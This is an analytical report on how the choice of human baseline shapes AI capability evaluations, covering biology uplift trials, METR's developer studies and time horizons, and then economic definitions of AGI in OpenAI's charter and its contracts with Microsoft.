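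*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that the people tested for human baselines are often whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or the researchers' collaborators. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That sample suits a claim about general ability, but it would be a poor baseline for a threshold about experts. Suppose 5 percent of adults, 40 percent of biology students and 90 percent of virologists can answer a typical question on some test. A model that answers half the questions correctly would score above the first two groups and well below the third.

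*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that people underperform when they lack time, tools or incentives, which may lead evaluators to overstate the model's risk. The standard asks developers to report at least how long people had and which resources they could use.

The people in a human baseline may now have AI help. Many capability thresholds refer to improving human performance or automating expert work without specifying whether the humans have that help, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and both could use the coding assistant Claude Code. The benchmark's own agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. That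 result compares the agent with people who could use AI, and the agent might have done better than an unaided person.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public trial of biological uplift in a physical laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

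The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. Before the assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. Participants then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

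| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. People with language models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a novice with a model was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it can't distinguish a moderate effect from none.

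One reason is that the researchers misjudged the baseline. They planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 percent. The actual rate was 6.6 percent, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But growing cells was much easier for unaided novices than expected. A company that relied on experts' guesses would have overestimated novices' ability to complete the core tasks and underestimated their ability to grow cells.

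Researchers can also change the baseline by designing the task differently. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends adding obstacles, such as mislabeled samples, that the control group may struggle to diagnose. These obstacles make a trial more sensitive, but they also lower the control group's success rate, so the size of the uplift depends partly on how the trial was designed.

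Tests on a computer have found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models or ask colleagues. This baseline represents fewer experts each year, as more of them work with AI.

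The people given the model also change over time. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to analyze. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices using them. As novices get more practice with chatbots, they may get more out of the same model, which would raise its measured uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that researchers who run uplift trials have described this problem in interviews.

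### What an internet-only group can look up

Search engines show AI-written answers in their results, so a control group with ordinary internet access uses AI even if nobody opens a chatbot. For example, a participant who searches for why a cell culture has turned cloudy gets a diagnosis from a language model.

Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block chatbots and AI answers in search results. They let the internet group read discussion forums but not post in them, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask for outside help. Zhang and colleagues instead told the control group to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI answer. They logged all use of models on the study's own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat.

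The effect of contamination is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let c be the success rate without AI and t the rate with the new model. If a share q of the control group uses some AI and gets a fraction s of the new model's benefit from it, then

measured uplift = (1 − q × s) × (t − c)

Suppose c is 20 percent and t is 50 percent, so the true uplift is 30 percentage points. If 5 percent of the control group secretly uses the new model, the measured uplift is 28.5 points. If everyone in the control group sees AI answers that are half as helpful as the new model's, the measured uplift is 15 points. A rule that triggers at 20 points would trigger in the first case but not in the second.

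Occasional cheating is a small problem compared with AI built into ordinary tools. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI in up to a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. AI use in the comparison group makes a model look less helpful than it is, so the trial understates the risk.

Even with AI blocked, the internet differs from that of 2021. Websites now carry articles written by language models, and people have posted several more years of instructional videos. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

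The AI group's tools can also change during a trial. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in the seventh and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, and the researchers let participants use them. This was realistic, since an attacker would also switch to a better model, but the result can't be attributed to any one model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed.

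### Developers who avoid working without AI

A trial also needs people who are willing to work without AI, and METR found that such people had become hard to recruit among software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one.

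The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20 percent. In fact, the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent). This is a strong reason not to replace the comparison group with a survey, at least for measuring speed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because developers were avoiding the half of the trial that did not allow AI.

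Some developers declined to take part in METR's study. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

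Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, six of them take 9 hours and four take 2 hours.

| Tasks in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 62 | 38% |
| Only the six that gain little from AI | 60 | 54 | 10% |

If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of 10 percent instead of 38. The better AI gets, the more such tasks developers will withhold, so the bias grows with the effect METR is trying to measure. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. Assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI would stop them from choosing among tasks, but more of them would refuse to join.

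### How time horizons are computed

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. People only have to do each task once, and METR can then compare every new model with the recorded times.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so successes in 1, 2 and 4 hours give a task length of 2 hours. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

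p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's human time and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The remaining quantity, h, is the time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to

p = h / (h + t)

A model with a 4-hour horizon then has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at a 1-hour task, 50 percent at a 4-hour task and 20 percent at a 16-hour task.

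The result depends heavily on which humans METR times. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as one that takes 2 hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

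Many of the human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that, in the set of 228 tasks METR used until mid-2026, each task typically had about four human attempts, and METR used an expert's figure for the 29 percent of tasks without valid measurements. The paper also found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

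*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent. This makes sense because an error that stretches every human time by the same factor shifts all the models' horizons together. The trend is therefore safer evidence than any single horizon, and a threshold set at a particular number of hours is subject to the larger error in individual horizons.

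A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how motivated the humans in the baseline are. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an alternative way to calculate the horizon is to find the task length at which the model's success rate falls below theirs. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses this method to get the figure in its title, which is more than 800,000 years. A commenter pointed to the analysis's own sensitivity check, in which well-rewarded people do about twice as well on the longest tasks and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 35.9 minutes.

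### What a horizon means when people use AI

By 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the models' capabilities. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 it published a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

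A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled newcomer 12 hours without AI. Few developers now work without AI, so the figure no longer indicates how long those tasks take in an ordinary office. It can still be a useful unit, as horsepower is for people who have never used a horse, provided METR keeps measuring it the same way.

Suppose a rule requires a company to halt development when a model's horizon reaches 40 hours, and a new model reaches 48. METR could replace its fixed baseline with a pegged one by timing people who work with AI help. If they worked twice as fast, every task would count as half as long, the same model's horizon would be 24 hours, and the company could continue.

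*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that the human participants in one part of METR's original task set were allowed to use language models, which mixes AI help into the human baseline. That analysis avoids the problem by having a language model estimate how long a median AI researcher would take without AI. New tools don't change this baseline, but nobody can check the estimate by timing a hypothetical researcher.

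### Evidence that skills fade

People who usually work with AI may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced AI software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

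The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the change came quickly. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so the patients or workload may have differed between the periods in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. It also covered 19 doctors and one visual skill, and did not test whether that skill recovered after a few weeks without the software. The study is a reason to check for fading skills in other fields, but it does not provide a rate of decline for programmers or biologists.

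METR's second trial is sometimes cited alongside it, but that trial measured something else. The developers did not want to work without AI, which doesn't show that they had become worse at working without it.

If unaided skills do fade, a control group without AI is not a fixed baseline, even if researchers block every AI tool. The group's performance would fall over time, which would make the benefit of AI look larger, whereas contamination makes that benefit look smaller.

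| Change on the human side | Measured uplift | Measured time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison group use AI | falls | falls |
| People get worse at working without AI | rises | rises |
| People get better at using AI | rises, if only the other group has AI | no change |

The two errors might cancel out, but nobody could tell from the result. An uplift that stayed at 20 points for five years could mean that nothing had changed, or that unaided performance had worsened while the amount of AI in the control group's search results had grown.

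### Ways to keep the comparison steady

One remedy is for researchers to give the control group a saved copy of the web from 2021, which would match OpenAI's biological threshold better than a firewall does. They would need permission to copy textbooks and videos, and they would also need a search engine that ran on the copy. Participants could still use what they had learned since 2021.

Researchers can archive a model in the same way and use it as the baseline in place of the group without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR gave some of them Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. No participant had to give up AI, and because METR set the task,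 participants could not avoid the tasks on which AI helps most.

The pilot measures only the speedup from one model to the next. If an earlier trial had found that people were 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as they were without AI, METR could multiply the two speedups to get a total of 2.7. This works only if both trials use similar people and tasks, and the errors multiply too. This method also requires the developer to keep the old model running.

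A second remedy is to record a control group's results once and reuse them, as METR does with its human times. This saves money and holds constant the participants' skills as well as their tools. But any chance error in the original sample affects every later comparison. In the laboratory trial's internet group, 5 of 76 people succeeded, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 percent. Later researchers would also have to copy the original conditions exactly. Hong and colleagues lowered the passing mark for producing a virus to a fifth of the original after the study ended, though before they knew which group had done better. Their results would not be comparable with those of a later study that used the old mark.

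A trial with separate groups using no AI, existing AI and the new model answers more questions, but it can be very expensive. Suppose the groups' success rates are 12, 30 and 36 percent. The new model then raises the success rate by 24 points over no AI and by 6 points over existing AI. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 24-point difference at the usual significance level, researchers need about 46 people per group. For the 6-point difference, they need about 960. The laboratory trial involved up to 156 hours of paid work per person, so groups of 960 would hardly be practical. Small trials will therefore tend to find no significant difference between the new model and existing AI even when a difference exists, and that result favors a company that wants to release its model.

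The last remedy is to drop the comparison and measure absolute success, which is whether a model, or a person using it, can complete the task at all. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of such a test, in which the company Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms and no human steering. This test has no control group to contaminate, and the same simulation can be used to test next year's model.

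A success rate on its own doesn't show how much the model contributed. In the laboratory trial, 68.8 percent of novices with language models managed to grow cells, but so did 55.3 percent of those without them. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift in the simulation. The absolute success rate is more informative for tasks that almost no novice can do alone, because the baseline is then close to zero and can hardly fall.

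### Measuring today's added risk

The post-AI comparison, in which the control group can use existing models, is the relevant one for deciding whether to release another model. People who might misuse the new model already have the existing ones, so a control group without them does not represent current attackers. This affects whom evaluators should recruit and how they should equip them.

Evaluators should give the comparison group the tools a capable person would use now, and let its members practice with them. They then have to measure the baseline again whenever the tools change, but recruitment is easier because nobody in the trial has to give up the tools they use every day.

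## Definitions of AGI tied to economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses economic value to determine which work counts in the comparison between AI systems and humans.

The charter uses this definition as a threshold. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. AGI was also a threshold in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, a major shareholder, until April 2026.

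The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or their value. It also doesn't specify which year's prices determine the value, and the choice of year matters a great deal.

### The Microsoft agreements

Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract repeats the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that, under the early agreements, Microsoft had no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI.

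A 2023 agreement added a financial test. According to The Information, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were capable of generating the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members, give the panel's definition of AGI or mention the profit test. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI, but the panel's confirmation of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended with that confirmation or in 2030, whichever came first.

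OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. If OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion a year and owed Microsoft 20 percent of it, each year of delay would cost OpenAI $6 billion. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that the panel took the final decision away from OpenAI.

| Agreement | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | the charter's definition | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
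| 2023 | ability to generate about $100 billion in total profits | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | a declaration by OpenAI that an expert panel verifies | revenue share, exclusivity and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | none in the announced terms | none of the announced terms |

The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they dropped the link to AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft has a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. The new terms still appear to be in force as of December 2026.

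### Why the target recedes

When AI can do a task cheaply, competition tends to push down the price of that task, and people then spend less on it. If value means what people currently pay, the task then makes up a smaller part of "economically valuable work". Automating the task can therefore move AI further from the AGI threshold.

Statisticians face a similar choice when they measure prices and output over time. They can use a base-year basket, which reflects what people bought and paid in a chosen year, or a current basket, which reflects what they buy and pay now. Suppose all work is worth 100 in the base year, AI masters tasks worth 60 of that, and the price of those tasks falls by 90 percent. If people buy the same amount of everything, they now spend 6 on those tasks and 40 on the rest.

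Base-year share = 60 / 100 = 60%

Current share = 6 / 46 = 13%

AI has passed the halfway mark by the first measure and is far from it by the second. More generally, if AI masters tasks with a base-year share of m, and their price falls to a fraction r of what it was, then

current share = m × r / (m × r + 1 − m)

The current share exceeds one half only if m is greater than 1 / (1 + r). AI would have to master about 91 percent of base-year work if the price fell by 90 percent (r = 0.1), and about 99 percent if it fell by 99 percent (r = 0.01).

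| Base-year value of the tasks AI has mastered | Spending on them after a 90% price fall | Spending on all work | Current share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 46 | 13% |
| 80 | 8 | 28 | 29% |
| 90 | 9 | 19 | 47% |
| 95 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 66% |

The current share falls only after customers start paying the lower price. A model could therefore pass the test in the laboratory and fail it a year after release, even though it has not changed.

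People may also buy more of something when it gets cheaper. If they buy three times as much of the mastered work, they spend 18 of 58 on it, or 31 percent. If they buy ten times as much, the share returns to 60 percent. But the remaining human work may become more expensive. If its price rises by a quarter and people buy the same amount of everything, AI's share falls from 13 to 11 percent.

Freezing the basket keeps the target from moving, but a very old basket gives strange results. Around 1800 most American workers farmed, so modern farm machinery outperforms people at much of the work in a basket from that year, though few people would consider that machinery a step toward AGI. A current basket is better for measuring how much of today's paid work AI could do, while a base-year basket is better for measuring how far AI has come since a given date.

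A definition could instead count what work is worth to the people who benefit from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI gave US consumers a surplus, or benefit beyond what they paid, of $172 billion a year. Translation still counts as valuable by this measure even when it is cheap. But surplus would be difficult to use in a contract because researchers have to estimate it, whereas they can look up a price.

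### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from October 2025 measure AI against fixed lists of paid work. One of them, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The best models' output was approaching the quality of these experts' work, and performance was improving roughly linearly.

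The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on whole freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects for it, mostly from workers on the freelance platform Upwork (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

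The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 percent, so its score was about twice as high when measured by number of projects as when measured by value.

By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent. Some of the increase probably came from a better setup, which gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize their drafts. But Fable 5 still scored almost twice as high as Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8, which reached 8.3 percent in much the same setup with a smaller budget.

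GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give very different impressions of how close AI is to human workers, mainly because GDPval's tasks are smaller. Even a perfect score on either would not show that an AI system meets the charter's definition. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. The Remote Labor Index also excludes teamwork, dealing with clients and all physical work.

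Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole list:

autoflation = 1 − (cost using the cheapest successful method for each project) / (cost using people only)

In the example above, the cost of all the work falls from 100 to 46, so autoflation is 54 percent. Lower prices raise autoflation because the list of projects stays the same, even though they shrink AI's share of current spending.

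### How task lists age

Even a new list can omit work that AI can already do. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so they would have done little to distinguish between models. That makes sense for a benchmark, but it lowers the score. If the list had included 60 writing projects and the best agent had completed 50 of them, its total would have been 56 of 300 (19 percent) instead of 6 of 240 (2.5 percent). If researchers drop whatever AI has mastered each time they draw up a new list, scores will keep starting near zero, and the target will keep moving further away, as it does with a current basket.

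A list that nobody updates has the opposite problem. It matches the market less and less as clients stop paying people for simple logos and start paying them to check AI's designs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, compares the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of human comparative advantage, the work at which people remain relatively better. Mazeika and colleagues expect AI to differ from earlier technology. An electronic calculator replaced human calculators but could not do their next jobs, whereas an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. This is plausible, but a high score on an old list can't confirm that an AI could learn new jobs.

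Published tasks can also end up in training data, which raises scores without making models better at other work. OpenAI released 220 of GDPval's tasks. The Remote Labor Index has only 10 public projects, and the 230 used for testing are private.

Judging can become less accurate over time even if the tasks stay the same. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models it passed far too many projects. It passed 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects and 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, while human judges passed 8.3 percent and 6.3 percent. Both models would cross a 15 percent threshold with the automated judge, but neither would with human judges. The automated judge did rank the models correctly, so it is still useful for comparing them.

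### A profit test

OpenAI's profit depends on its competitors as well as its technology. Suppose its AI can do work for which customers would pay up to $300 billion a year, and running it costs $100 billion a year. As the only seller, OpenAI could make almost $200 billion a year and reach a total profit of $100 billion in about six months. If rivals with equally good models pushed the price of the same work down to $105 billion a year, OpenAI would need 20 years, even if it kept every customer. A company could also reach $100 billion in profit with much less capable AI if it had a profitable advertising business.

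The reported wording made the test harder to apply because it required only the "ability" to generate the profits. OpenAI could have argued that its systems would earn $100 billion if it raised prices or spent less on research, and Microsoft could have replied that customers would leave. If the companies had counted only actual profits, OpenAI could have reached the threshold sooner by cutting research or later by building more data centers. Microsoft could also have affected the timing, since it sold OpenAI much of its computing power.

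The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If that forecast was right, a test based on actual profits could not have detected even a large advance in AI before then.

Inflation makes a fixed profit target easier to reach, as it does with the $500 million revenue test in California and New York law. But the $100 billion target may not have been fixed. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion, rising 20 percent a year from 2025, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*. The two amounts are close enough to suggest, but not prove, that the AGI test used the same sum. If it did, the target would have reached about $229 billion by 2029 (92 × 1.2⁵).

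The test also depended on a cap on investors' returns, because it defined AGI by the most that early investors could receive. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, so there is no longer a maximum from which to calculate the threshold.

### Why parties still choose money

Defining AGI in terms of money has advantages in a contract. Companies already keep accounts, auditors check them, and courts are used to settling disputes over them. Prices also measure unlike tasks, such as drafting a lease and editing a video, in a single unit. A paying customer is better evidence that work is useful than a benchmark score, which a developer can raise by training for the test. In early 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*.

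The profit test also protected Microsoft by keeping OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before the early investors had a chance to earn their full return. Although the test was a poor definition of AGI, it was a sensible way to protect an investor, and that purpose didn't require measuring intelligence.

An expert panel could have examined what the models do, but it would have had to interpret "most economically valuable work". In the basket example, members who used base-year prices would have put AI's share at 60 percent, above the threshold, while members who used current prices would have put it at 13 percent. The April 2026 agreement avoids the problem by using calendar dates and a cap on payments, which don't require anyone to decide what AGI is.

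OpenAI's leaders have also put less weight on the term. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. OpenAI's *Our principles*, which Altman published in April 2026, keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but begins with preventing a few people or companies from controlling the technology. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes this as a shift from a future AGI toward present questions of power. In November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on AI and proposed measuring superintelligence against human ability rather than by the market value of its work.

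The charter's promise to help a rival still depends on the 2018 definition. If OpenAI values work at current prices, a rival's AI could master most of the work people did for a living in 2018 and still not count as close to AGI, because that work would have become cheap.
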